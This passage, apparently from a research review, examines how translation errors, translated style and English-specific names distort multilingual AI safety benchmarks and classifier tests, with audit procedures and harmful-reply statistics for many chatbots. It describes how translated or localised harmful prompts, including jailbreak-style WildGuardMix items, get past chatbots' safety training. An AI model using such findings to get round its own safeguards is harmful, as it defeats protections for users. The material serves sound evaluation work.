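The method is good at finding a few bad items in a sound translation, but poor at detecting a translation that is bad throughout. If a translator softened every Swahili prompt by the same amount, gamma would absorb the effect and Swahili would look like a hard language. In a simulation where half the prompts were made harder in the same direction, 60% of the 40 supposedly stable prompts were affected, which is worse than picking at random. The results also depend on the reference language. When the researchers replaced English with another language, the lists of the 100 highest tau values shared only about 55 entries on average.

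### What the audit of MultiJail found

Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali then rated all 945 translations in their languages, on a scale from 1 (unintelligible) to 5 (excellent). They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, so 11% of these human translations had problems.

A tester cannot work out from these figures how many labels are wrong. Raters were told to judge the translation, not the harm, and could give a 3 to some translations that had lost a key meaning. So some of the 66 may need a new label as well, and some of the 40 may still be recognisably harmful. Each language also apparently had only one rater, so nobody checked the ratings.

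Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in tau. But six of the 50 most extreme tau values came from translations rated 1 or 2, compared with about two expected by chance. The Bengali hot-wiring prompt had a tau of 8.2, one of the highest in the study.

These findings are compatible because the 1% describes all the translations together, and most of them were fine. Raters gave 839 of the 945 a 4 or a 5, so quality varied too little to explain much of the variation in tau. The bad translations had an average tau of 0.58, against 0.13 for the good ones. A group that makes up a share p of the items and differs from the rest by d on average accounts for p(1 − p)d² of the variance. With p at 4% and d at 0.46, that is about 0.008. The total variance of tau is probably at least 0.7, judging by the averages reported for all the languages, so bad translations would account for roughly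 1% of it, though they can still include some of the worst items in the test.

An extreme tau is weak evidence of a mistranslation. Of the 50 most extreme items, 44 had no severe translation error. The Thai version of the hot-wiring prompt, for example, had a tau of 7.9 but no rating of 2 or below. Native speakers reviewed 30 extreme prompts with perfect translations and found that 12 involved a concept foreign to the culture or sounded more or less threatening than the original. Most of the worst translations (34 of 40) did not produce an extreme tau, so a tester who read only the outliers would have missed them.

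The 1% also excludes any effect that translation has on a whole language, because gamma absorbs it. The study therefore doesn't show that translation accounts for only 1% of the gap between English and other languages.

The "warm a car" prompt shows how a translation error can affect refusal studies and classifier tests differently. Chatbots responded safely to the Bengali version only 43% of the time, which is surprisingly low for a harmless question. Some chatbots may have guessed the original meaning. The grading scale may also have lowered the rate, because both of its safe grades describe refusals and neither fits a helpful answer to a harmless question. A classifier test has no such grader, but if the prompt kept its original harmful label, the test would count every correct pass as a miss.

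GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English prompts (14%) as harmless or mostly harmless from their wording, which adds to the doubts about MultiJail's original labels. One of these prompts is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

### What translation-quality scores measure

Developers often use automatic scores to show that a translation is good. LaBSE converts the source and the translation into vectors and measures how close they are, which roughly indicates whether the texts have similar meanings. COMET is trained on human ratings to predict a translation's quality by comparing it with a trusted reference translation. CometKiwi makes a similar prediction without a reference, which makes it convenient for new test sets.

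All of these checks assess the sentence as a whole, but the harm may depend on one word. A translation can say "warm" instead of "hot-wire" and get everything else right. A softened threat may even read more smoothly than a faithful one. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that CometKiwi measures adequacy and fluency, not whether a harmful request remains harmful. Their translations averaged 0.866 out of 1, and they retranslated only the seven that scored below 0.70. They relied on native speakers to check whether the harm had survived in a small sample.

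The scores also agree only weakly with native speakers' ratings. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on MultiJail using rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. LaBSE's correlation with the native ratings was 0.18 in Bengali, 0.15 in Thai and −0.02 in Chinese. COMET and CometKiwi did somewhat better in Bengali (0.34 and 0.29) and Thai (0.25 and 0.27), but reached only about 0.1 in Chinese. The correlations would probably be higher on a set with more bad translations, since it is hard to rank items that are nearly all good. Even so, a high score is not enough reason to skip human review.

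Another common check is to translate the text back and compare the result with the original. In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this for translations from Singlish, a colloquial Singaporean mix of English, Malay, Hokkien and other languages. On 20 sentences translated by GPT-4o mini, the similarity after back-translation was 77 out of 100 for Chinese, 80 for Malay and 81 for Tamil. When people rated a larger sample, Tamil came last by a wide margin. Annotators said that the Tamil often had softer insults and politer words even where the meaning was correct, a difference that was not reflected in the back-translation score.

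Direct similarity between source and translation had a different weakness. Human translations scored about 67 in Chinese but only 31 in Tamil, so a single cut-off for both languages would either accept bad Chinese translations or reject good Tamil ones.

### Which harms survive translation

*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces CompositeHarm, a test set for comparing two kinds of harmful prompt. Half of its 280 English prompts are worded to deceive, and half describe harms in realistic contexts. NLLB translated them into Hindi, Assamese, Marathi, Kannada and Gujarati, and students fluent in each language checked and corrected the translations. The researchers then tested three chatbots, so their results again concern replies rather than classifier scores.

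On average, 4.7% of replies were harmful in English, 6.1% in Hindi and about 22% in Gujarati and Kannada. Shukla and colleagues report that the increase was steeper for the deceptive prompts than for the contextual ones. This suggests that many of the deceptive prompts kept their harm in translation, since a chatbot is unlikely to give a harmful reply to a request that has become harmless. The smaller increase for the contextual prompts could mean that the translations lost some of the harm or that the chatbots recognised it better. Shukla and colleagues also note that the contextual prompts contributed little to the counts and mainly produced confused or irrelevant replies, so the comparison is weak.

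The paper attributes the many replies in Indian languages that were neither refusals nor harmful to a breakdown of safety outside English. But by its own figures, such replies made up 56% of the total in both English and Gujarati and 57.5% in Kannada, so translation was probably not the main cause.

A single prompt can make a whole category seem to transfer poorly, and one prompt in MultiJail makes physical crimes seem to transfer worst. Among the 100 highest tau values, theft had the highest average, at 4.0, but eight of its 18 entries are the hot-wiring prompt in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, which is lower than for most other categories.

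The individual errors are more informative than the categories. Several of the worst mistranslations in MultiJail involve an informal English word for a specific act, such as "hot-wire", and the Tamil translations from Singlish lost the force of insults and slang. Harm that depends on one colloquial word is probably the most likely to be lost in translation, because a request that spells out the act and its purpose gives the translator several chances to preserve the harm. This is a reasonable guide to which items to check first, though nobody seems to have tested it directly on a large set.

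### Repairing translations

Ning and colleagues had language models assess the draft translations for LinguaSafe's adapted prompts and rewrite the weak ones. The assessing model listed errors as critical, major or minor, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the draft would serve as a safety test. The rewriting model worked from the list of errors. The researchers instructed the models not to soften the harm and to return a fixed sentence if they refused, which makes refusals easy to find and count. Human reviewers recorded their confidence in each result, and low-confidence items went to experts.

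In a random sample of 500 items, plain translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. The full process reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. It is unclear how many of the errors changed the harm. The process aimed to adapt names, currencies and idioms, so a correct translation with an American phone number might have counted as an error. If all the remaining Bengali errors had made prompts harmless, a classifier with a true recall of 90% could score as low as 79%. The actual effect is likely to be much smaller.

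LinguaSafe's instructions allowed the harm to increase but not to decrease, which could bias a test in the other direction. This rule guards against prompts that lose their harm, but a prompt that is more blatant in Malay than in English is also easier to catch, so a classifier's language gap could appear smaller than it is. Asking for the same severity would be better for comparisons between languages.

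Ge and colleagues tried to keep translations as harmful as the originals by giving the translation model good examples. Three language models each translated 20 Singlish sentences, half of them harmful, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Over three rounds, annotators picked the best translations or wrote their own. They preferred a human version for 18 of the 20 Malay sentences, often because they wanted colloquial spellings, and for 11 of the 20 in each of the other two languages. GPT-4o mini then translated new sentences using a prompt that contained the most similar of these examples and an instruction not to make the tone more polite.

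People rated the new translations for meaning and tone on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.83 in Chinese, 4.09 in Malay and 2.49 in Tamil, compared with 4.07, 4.08 and 3.30 for the 20 hand-picked example translations. The Chinese and Malay results are encouraging, but the Tamil translations are too poor for a safety test without heavy correction. Only two people rated the Tamil, and they tended to give low marks, but even the examples did not score well in Tamil. Ge and colleagues point out that much Singlish slang has no direct Tamil equivalent. In such cases it may be better to have a Tamil speaker write a new prompt than to keep repairing the translation. The researchers did not have people rate translations made without the examples, so we can't tell how much the examples helped.

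### An audit procedure

The following procedure assumes a set with English originals, inherited labels and at least two native readers per language.

1. Check the English labels. Remove or relabel prompts that are harmless as written, before their labels spread to every language.

2. Tell translators to keep the harm and to flag what they cannot translate. *IndicSafe* gave its translators this instruction. Software needs a fixed refusal message for the same purpose.

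3. Account for every planned item. Count refusals, empty outputs, incomplete texts and text still in English, separately for each language and category. Retry the failures from the English source, and report coverage as a share of all planned items.

4. Screen the translations automatically. Quality scores can find garbled text. For changes in harm, it is better to ask specific questions. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had two language models check whether each translation kept the requested action, its target, its constraints and its actionable content. Lists of toxic words can help find harm added to harmless items, but will also flag words that are offensive only in some contexts.

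5. Have native speakers label the translations without seeing the English or the old label. A reader who knows what the prompt was supposed to say may read the harm back into it. Afterwards, show them the English so that they can identify the error. They should read every item that the screening flagged, every item that depends on slang, and a random sample of the rest.

6. Estimate the error rate from the random sample alone, since the flagged items are worse than average. The sample needs to be reasonably large. The reviewers for *IndicSafe* read 50 to 100 prompts per language. If they had found no errors at all, the true error rate could still have been about 6% with 50 prompts or 3% with 100, at 95% confidence.

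7. Retranslate the faulty items and have someone new label them. If an item still fails, relabel it for use within that language only, or remove it from every language, including English.

8. Run several classifiers and look for items that do unexpectedly badly. For each item, take the share of classifiers that label it correctly in English and subtract the share that label it correctly in translation, then subtract the average difference for that language. What remains is a crude version of tau. Send the most extreme items back to a native speaker, but change or remove them only if that person finds an error. Removing items just because classifiers fail on them would erase the real language gap along with the false one.

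9. Publish recall and false-positive rates from before and after the corrections, with the number of items that reviewers retranslated, relabelled or removed. If recall in Bengali rises from 80% to 86% while English stays at 90%, at least six points of the original ten-point gap came from faulty test items.

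## Measuring the effect of translated style on scores

A translation can pass every check for errors and still read like a translation. If a classifier's scores depend on that style, they will differ between a translated test set and native text with the same content, and correcting mistranslations will not remove the difference.

### What makes text sound translated

*The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes four features of translationese. Translations tend to be simpler than native text (simplification), spell out more (explicitation) and use more standard wording (normalisation). They also keep traces of the source language (interference).

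All four can appear in one harmless sentence. A correct Spanish translation of "Grab your jacket, it's freezing out" is "Toma tu chaqueta, porque hace mucho frío fuera." It simplifies "freezing" to "very cold" and replaces the casual "grab" with a neutral word for "take". It adds "porque" (because), which the English left unsaid, and keeps "tu" (your), although Spanish speakers would usually say "the jacket". Someone in Spain might write "Llévate la chaqueta, que hace un frío que pela", using an idiom about cold that peels the skin.

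The translation has no errors, and a Spanish speaker could have written it. The difference shows only in how often certain features occur across a lot of text. *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (Pylypenko, Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the features researchers count. Short words and a small vocabulary are signs of simplification, common word sequences suggest standard wording, and unusual patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech suggest interference.

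### How well software detects translated text

Software can detect translationese very accurately in the kind of text it was trained on. Rabinovich and Wintner (2015) trained classifiers to tell original English from English translated from French in *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese*. The classifiers used only how often function words such as "the" and "whereas" occurred in chunks of about 2,000 words. Accuracy was 96% to 98% within each of four collections: European Parliament debates, Canadian Parliament debates, literary classics and TED talks.

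When Rabinovich and Wintner trained a classifier to tell translations from originals in one collection and tested it on another, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, against 50% for guessing. It was only about 60% even when they trained on speeches from one parliament and tested on speeches from the other. A novel differs from a speech much more than a translated speech differs from an original one, so patterns learned from speeches are of little use on novels. When the researchers had software group texts from several collections without labels, it sorted them perfectly by collection rather than by whether they were translated.

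Newer detectors have a similar weakness. Pylypenko and colleagues trained the language model BERT to detect translations among parliamentary paragraphs of about 80 words. It was right 91% to 94% of the time when the training and test translations came from the same source language, but only 65% to 83% of the time when they came from different ones. Some of what it had learned was evidently specific to the source language it was trained on. A detector trained on debates is therefore a poor way to check whether someone else's test prompts are translations, especially as prompts are often a single sentence.

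Translationese detectors can also succeed by relying on cues other than translation style. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) looked for this problem using 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half original and half translated from Spanish. Earlier work had shown that BERT relied partly on place names, because the translated speeches mentioned Spanish places more often.

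Borah and colleagues grouped the paragraphs by topic without using information about which were translations. They then labelled every paragraph in a topic as original or translated, whichever was more common in that topic. Up to 62% of these labels were correct, so they recommend treating 62%, not 50%, as the baseline for detectors on this data. The figure is an upper limit on how much topic contributes, since some of the words that defined the topics may be real signs of translation.

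Safety tests can have the same problem. If the translated prompts mention American places and the native prompts mention local ones, the two sets differ in content as well as style, so a difference in scores cannot be attributed to style alone.

### Two cases from outside safety

The clearest example of translation distorting a test comes from XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators translated the two sentences of each English pair separately. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) points out that a word shared by both English sentences may therefore be translated as two different words. Models rely heavily on shared words to decide that one sentence follows from the other, so even correct translations can lead to wrong answers.

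Artetxe and colleagues translated a model's English training data into Finnish and back, so that it too read like a translation. The model's average accuracy over XNLI's 15 languages rose from 81.0% to 83.2%. On a new test that Spanish speakers had written directly in Spanish, the model scored 81.0% with the original training data and 80.8% with the back-translated data, which suggests that the XNLI gain did not come from better understanding of other languages. After professional translators put the Spanish test into English, back-translated training raised accuracy from 77.5% to 78.8%.

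With the original English training data, the model also did better on the Spanish originals than on their English translations (81.0% against 77.5%). Translation seems to have lowered its score more than the change of language did. Translation could also lower the score of a safety classifier that reads a prompt and reply together, if a translator handled the two separately, because a word that links the reply to a harmful request in English might be translated differently in each.

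Zhang and Toral found the opposite effect in an annual contest for translation systems, where translated text made the test easier. Only about half of the text the systems had to translate was native, and the rest had already been translated from the language the systems were translating into. Zhang and Toral compared human ratings of the output on the two halves for 17 translation directions over three years. The best system always scored higher on the text that was already a translation, by 0.1 to 25 points out of 100.

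Rankings changed too. In the 2018 Chinese-to-English contest, one system came ninth on native Chinese text and first on translated Chinese text. However, the native and translated texts came from different news articles, so subject matter may account for some of these differences.

Translated style can therefore make a test harder or easier, and it can favour one system over another. Neither case involves harmful text, so neither shows whether translated style will raise or lower a safety classifier's scores.

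### What happened to toxicity scores

The most direct evidence on harm comes from Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a comment is. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an English test set, treats the score as a probability and labels a text toxic if its score is above 0.5. Toxicity here means rude or disrespectful language likely to make people leave a discussion. A politely worded request for help with a crime may score low, so results from Perspective may not apply to safety classifiers.

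In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) translated 1,000 toxic English comments into several languages. Perspective's scores fell in every language except Portuguese, possibly because Perspective is more lenient in the languages where they fell. When the researchers translated the comments back into English, the scores fell further in most cases. The originals and back-translations are both in English, so different leniency across languages cannot explain the gap between their scores. Softened meaning, plainer style or both could explain it.

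Harmless text sometimes scores as more toxic after translation. *Aya Model* (2024) describes translating non-toxic English prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* into 14 languages. Perspective rated about 5% more of the prompts as toxic in German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese than in the other ten languages.

These two results are less contradictory than they look. If researchers start with prompts that all score below 0.5, random changes in the scores can only add toxic verdicts. If they start with very toxic comments, scores have more room to fall than to rise. Scores are therefore likely to move somewhat towards the middle even if translation has no consistent effect. This doesn't explain why four languages stood out in the Aya test, since every language had the same prompts.

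Pozzobon and colleagues also ran a smaller test that largely rules out translation errors as the cause of the score differences, at least for Portuguese. They translated 50 clearly toxic English sentences with Google Translate and checked the Portuguese by hand. 34 scored higher in Portuguese than in English. If rises and falls were equally likely, 34 or more rises would occur less than 1% of the time. Some scores changed substantially in each direction. One fell from 0.74 to 0.28 and another rose from 0.31 to 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would have classified both sentences differently after translation.

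The average score in this test was also higher in German. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Perspective uses separate models for German and Portuguese, which may be why these two languages behave differently. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective also overrates the toxicity of German, so translation probably did not cause the high German scores. A tester who saw only the translated sentences could easily have attributed the high scores to their style.

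Perspective has also changed over the years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when the English *RealToxicityPrompts* were rescored, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and about 200 changed from non-toxic to toxic. Scores for English and translated text are comparable only if they come from the same version of Perspective.

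Perspective will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and it will then be impossible to repeat any of this work. Jigsaw stopped handling access requests in February.

### Why a high correlation can hide a shift

Jain and colleagues built a test of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, mostly from real web pages. In nine of the languages they found too little toxic text, partly because the web collection they used excluded pages containing words on a list of bad words. They filled the gap with about 70,000 machine translations. Perspective's scores for the original and translated texts had a linear correlation of 0.725. They took this as a sign that a small amount of translated data is not necessarily a problem.

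A correlation shows whether texts that score high in one language also score high in the other, but not whether scores are higher overall in one language. Suppose four toxic comments score 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.95 in English, and each scores 0.20 less in translation. The correlation is 1, but with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches all four in English and only two in translation, so recall falls from 100% to 50%.

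A correlation of 0.725 also allows many individual scores to change, since it accounts for only about half the variation in the scores. A developer who wants to show that translation hasn't affected a test should report the average change in score and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, separately for harmful and harmless items.

The dataset also makes translated style a clue to toxicity, a problem that a correlation cannot reveal. Translations make up about 31% of the prompts in each of the nine languages on average, and they all come from toxic originals. A classifier that had picked up this clue could separate toxic from harmless prompts in those languages partly by style. The same flaw arises in any safety test that combines translated harmful prompts with native harmless ones, so both sets should be produced the same way.

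### Recent work on current models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Perspective experiments with a current safety classifier, but some recent studies come close. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses a newer toxicity classifier, OmniTOX, to check whether translation systems add toxicity. The classifier's scores differ between languages even for harmless text, so the method first subtracts a baseline:

z_debiased = z − μ_l,

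where z is the classifier's raw score on a log-odds scale and μ_l is its average for harmless sentences in language l. If that average is −4 in English and −3 in Thai, a Thai translation has to score one point higher than its English source before the method registers any increase. After this correction, the paper found that translation systems generally preserved the toxicity of the source.

The correction is easy to make, and a tester could apply it to any classifier that gives a numerical score. But it works only if translated style shifts the scores of harmful and harmless sentences by the same amount. If translated style makes insults milder but doesn't change ordinary sentences, a baseline from harmless text won't show the effect.

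*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a measure it calls Safety Cost to compare the costs of safety training for chatbots in different languages. Repeating the judging on back-translated text changed the measure by at most 0.07 and by almost nothing on average, and individual results from the two rounds had a correlation of about 0.8. This is good evidence that the language of judging did not bias the study, but the study concerns chatbots' behaviour, not whether a classifier flags a translated prompt.

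Language models used as judges can prefer translated style. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of texts in 30 languages, one written by a person and one produced by back-translation. They presented each pair in both orders and counted only consistent choices. GPT-4o's preference for the back-translated version was small in languages with plenty of training text but much larger in those with little.

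GPT-4o, which was judging quality rather than harm, tended to choose text whose internal representation was closer to English and whose wording was easier to predict from an English version. But many safety classifiers are built on language models, and a model that processes translated text more like English may also recognise harm in it more easily. A model asked to choose between a translated prompt and a native speaker's rewrite may also favour the translation.

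### Formal and colloquial language

Translation tends to produce standard, fairly formal language, while abuse is often colloquial. Ge and colleagues saw insults become softer and more polite in the Tamil translations from Singlish. A translated test set may therefore contain too little colloquial abuse.

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) tested ten chatbots on the same 500 harmful prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian. GPT-4o rewrote the formal prompts in colloquial language, and native speakers corrected the rewrites. The table shows the percentage of unsafe chatbot replies, not classifier scores.

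| Chatbot | Formal | Colloquial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 19.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.0 | 18.2 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.4 | 13.2 | +1.8 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | +3.0 |
| Sailor2 8B | 40.2 | 32.8 | −7.4 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | 7.2 | 9.2 | +2.0 |
| SahabatAI 9B | 13.6 | 19.8 | +6.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 4.8 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | +0.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | +2.2 |

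Eight of the ten chatbots gave more unsafe replies to colloquial prompts, but most of the differences are small. GPT-4o's increase is four prompts out of 500, and Gemma's is two. The average rise is 1.2 points, or 2.2 without Sailor2, whose rate of unsafe replies fell sharply. GPT-4o also graded the replies, and all ten chatbots are now old. The results suggest that a test in formal Indonesian would slightly understate how often chatbots reply unsafely in that language, at least for chatbots of that generation.

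A newer Bengali study suggests the opposite. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots and counted 63.3% of replies to formal Bengali prompts as at least partly unsafe, against 45.8% for colloquial ones. They attribute the gap to writing style. But the formal prompts read like newspaper investigations, while the colloquial ones were requests for help, often mixed with English. The apparent journalistic purpose may have made the chatbots more likely to answer, and the English words may have made the colloquial prompts easier to recognise as harmful.

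Islam and colleagues also ran two current safety classifiers on all the replies, including those to English prompts. They compared the verdicts with those of a language-model judge that agreed fairly well with people. GPT-OSS-Safeguard's kappa with the judge was 0.667, while Llama Guard 4's was 0.014, almost no better than chance. Any effect of style could therefore differ greatly between classifiers, but these overall figures don't separate the results for formal and colloquial text.

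Even on ordinary tasks, which style is harder for models depends on the language. *LoraxBench* (2025) found that models consistently handled casual Javanese better than formal Javanese, but showed no consistent pattern in Sundanese or Madurese. It suggests that this is because casual Javanese is more common in the available text, while speakers of the other two languages use formal styles more often online. A tester should find out which style people use when writing to the product, and not assume that either one is harder.

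### Which way style pushes the scores

Machine translation probably lowers toxicity scores for abusive comments in most languages, though Portuguese is a clear exception. The best evidence is the back-translation result, but it comes from one tool that is about to close, and it does not separate the effect of style from the effect of lost meaning.

It is unknown whether translated style raises or lowers a classifier's recall on harmful requests. Plainer and more polite wording may remove cues that the classifier relies on, which would lower recall. Wording that stays close to English may be more familiar to the classifier, which would raise recall. The first effect is probably stronger for insults, where much of the harm is in the wording, and the second for requests that describe a crime in plain terms. Chatbot results don't resolve this either. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found in *Minionese*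 that repeatedly translated prompts often led to more unsafe replies than prompts translated once, but repeated translation can change the meaning as well as the style.

A tester can measure the effect of translated style by asking native speakers to rewrite correct translations as they would naturally say them, keeping every name and detail and the same degree of harm. The classifier then scores both versions. If recall and the false-positive rate both rise or both fall after the rewrite, style has mainly shifted the level of the scores, and a different threshold may correct it. If one version has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate, the classifier is better at separating harmful from harmless text in that version's style.

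The test needs several hundred pairs. Suppose that, out of 300 harmful prompts, a classifier catches 20 only in the translated version and 10 only in the rewritten one. Recall is then 3.3 points higher on the translations, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so 300 pairs would not be enough to show that style had an effect.

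## Replacing English names, scenarios and kinds of harm

After mistranslations and stiff wording are corrected, a Swahili translation of an English test prompt can still be about an American bank or school. If such details help a classifier recognise harm, the translated test will overstate how well the classifier does on text that Swahili speakers write themselves.

### What a correct translation keeps

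Names are the easiest part to notice. A faithful translator keeps references to the FBI, Social Security numbers and American political parties. Slurs are harder to handle because the translator can keep the English word, which local people may never use, or pick a local one, which may be milder or aimed at a different group.

A translated prompt also keeps the form of the English request. Many English safety prompts are one-sentence commands to write or explain something, and others put the request inside a long fictional scenario. People writing to a chatbot in another language may do neither. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TukaBench* that multilingual speakers in Africa often mix two languages in one sentence, which a translation of an English prompt would not normally do.

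Missing kinds of harm are harder to notice than English names or scenarios. An American test set is unlikely to have any prompts about Indonesian separatism, for example, so its translation probably won't either.

*CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests safety judgements about prompts for image generators, distinguishes harms that anyone can see from harms that only people with local knowledge would recognise. A smiling tourist holding up two fingers looks harmless, but in Britain the gesture is an insult if the back of the hand faces outward. A translated test rarely includes gestures or other codes specific to the target country, because its original writers had no reason to think of them.

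### Why English content might help a classifier

When a classifier is trained on English examples of harm, or on translations of them, many of the examples labeled "harmful" contain American names and scenarios. A translated test set contains similar ones, while natively written text contains others that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts in English, 82% of their translations into another language, and 74% of harmful prompts written by native speakers of that language. The translated test would show a gap of 8 points, but users would experience a gap of 16.

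The argument depends on which cues the classifier has learned to use. If it detects a request for help with fraud from the description of the fraud, changing the name of the bank should make little difference. A local name may even be the stronger cue if the classifier has learned to associate it with a violent group. English content can also make a prompt harder, which may explain some of the well-translated outliers that Zhang and colleagues found in MultiJail.

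Four recent projects replaced the English content to see whether the results changed. All four studied chatbots, so none of the results below are classifier scores.

### Swapping names in 60 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* released the largest of the four datasets, MSafeTemp, in October 2026. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, took English prompts and replaced the words that carried the harm with labelled blanks. It then translated the resulting templates and filled the blanks in two ways, generic and localised. In a harmless equivalent, "Write a complaint to [bank]", the generic version might say "a large bank", and the localised version would name a bank that people in the country use.

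The local names came from a "cultural card" for each language, a list of groups, organisations, events and institutions. In the localised version the model could also rephrase the sentence around the name. A second model checked that each prompt was still harmful, coherent and in the right language.

The researchers built one test from 200 HarmBench prompts in 60 languages and another from 500 WildGuardMix prompts in 44 languages. The HarmBench prompts are short, direct requests, while nearly all the WildGuardMix prompts contain an attempt to get around a chatbot's safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies.

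| Chatbot | HarmBench, English original | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localised | WildGuardMix, English original | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
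| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Localised prompts led to fewer harmful replies than translated ones in 14 of the 16 comparisons. When the researchers compared the two versions language by language for seven of the chatbots, localisation significantly lowered the rate of harmful replies for five of them on HarmBench and six on WildGuardMix. The rate clearly rose only for Apertus 8B, by about two points on HarmBench.

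This seems to be evidence against the idea that translated prompts are easier for safety systems, but the translated and localised versions may not cover the same requests. A local name suited only about 27% of the HarmBench templates, and the translated averages in the language-by-language test are almost identical to those for the full set. Some of the difference, such as the large fall for Apertus 70B, may therefore come from which requests could be localised.

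A smaller experiment avoids this problem. In 12 languages, the researchers tested the same requests with generic names, with local names and wording changed only for grammatical agreement, and with local names and free rephrasing. Apertus 8B gave harmful replies to 11.2%, 13.1% and 13.9% of these prompts respectively, and Olmo 3.1 32B to 14.0%, 13.3% and 14.4%. On matched requests, local names therefore made little difference to how often the chatbots gave harmful replies.

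They did change which requests failed. The researchers measured the overlap between the two sets of failures as

overlap = failures with both kinds of name / failures with at least one kind of name,

which would be 1 if the same requests failed each time. It was 0.45 and 0.40 for the two chatbots. Of the failures that occurred with only one kind of name, about 45% occurred only with local names. The researchers conclude that localised prompts reach failures that translation misses.

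This conclusion depends on how much the failures from two sets of generic names would overlap, which the experiment did not measure. Chatbots can be inconsistent from one generic name to the next. On the WildGuardMix templates, testing a single name missed about half of the templates that at least one name could break. If each of two generic names independently broke half of a group of vulnerable templates, a quarter would break with both names and three quarters with at least one, giving an overlap of 0.33. The overlap would be higher if some templates were much more vulnerable than others. An overlap of 0.40 to 0.45 may therefore be no lower than two generic names would produce. And if local and generic names were interchangeable, about half of the failures that occur with only one type of name would occur with local names, which is close to the 45% observed.

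MSafeTemp is also an imperfect test of carried-over English content. The model filled the blanks in its "translated" prompts with generic words in the target language, which removed many of the American names. MSafeTemp therefore compares generic content with local content, and a standard translated test set would contain more American content than either version.

The localised text is machine-generated. Gemma wrote the cultural cards and another model checked them, but people reviewed only the cards for the few languages used to develop the method. Across 15 sets of ratings in 11 languages, native or fluent speakers scored the prompts at 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. A classifier that agreed perfectly with these raters would appear to have a 35% false-positive rate, so anyone reusing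 the harmless prompts should have local people relabel them.

The "harmful" labels come from the English originals, and the researchers acknowledge that a local slur or extremist group can make a prompt more severe than its original. The grader, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, may also have introduced errors, since Llama Guard 4 agreed with it only moderately about which replies were harmful (kappa 0.40). If the grader misses harm that depends on a local name, the localised rates are too low. The researchers repeated some comparisons with other judges, but not the one between translated and localised prompts.

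### Western and African settings

Human writers can adapt a prompt's setting as well as its names. Akinode and colleagues took 100 harmful English prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and produced two versions of them in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. For the first, translators corrected machine translations and kept the Western context. For the second, two native speakers rewrote the English prompts for African settings before translation, and the translators then adjusted the names again, for example replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in the Swahili version.

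GPT-4.1 sorted the chatbots' replies into those that fulfilled the harmful request, those that refused it, and those that did neither, usually because they were off the point or the chatbot had apparently not understood. Akinode and colleagues call the last group "deflected", a label that distinguishes confused chatbots from safe ones.

They also tested the rewritten prompts in English, which lets readers compare the effects of language and setting. The table averages the percentages across nine chatbots, weighting each chatbot and each African language equally. Grok 3 has no results for isiXhosa.

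| Prompts | Harmful reply | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Western setting | 5.8 | 1.8 | 92.4 |
| English, African setting | 17.0 | 7.0 | 76.0 |
| African languages, Western setting | 15.3 | 10.5 | 74.2 |
| African languages, African setting | 20.5 | 20.2 | 59.3 |

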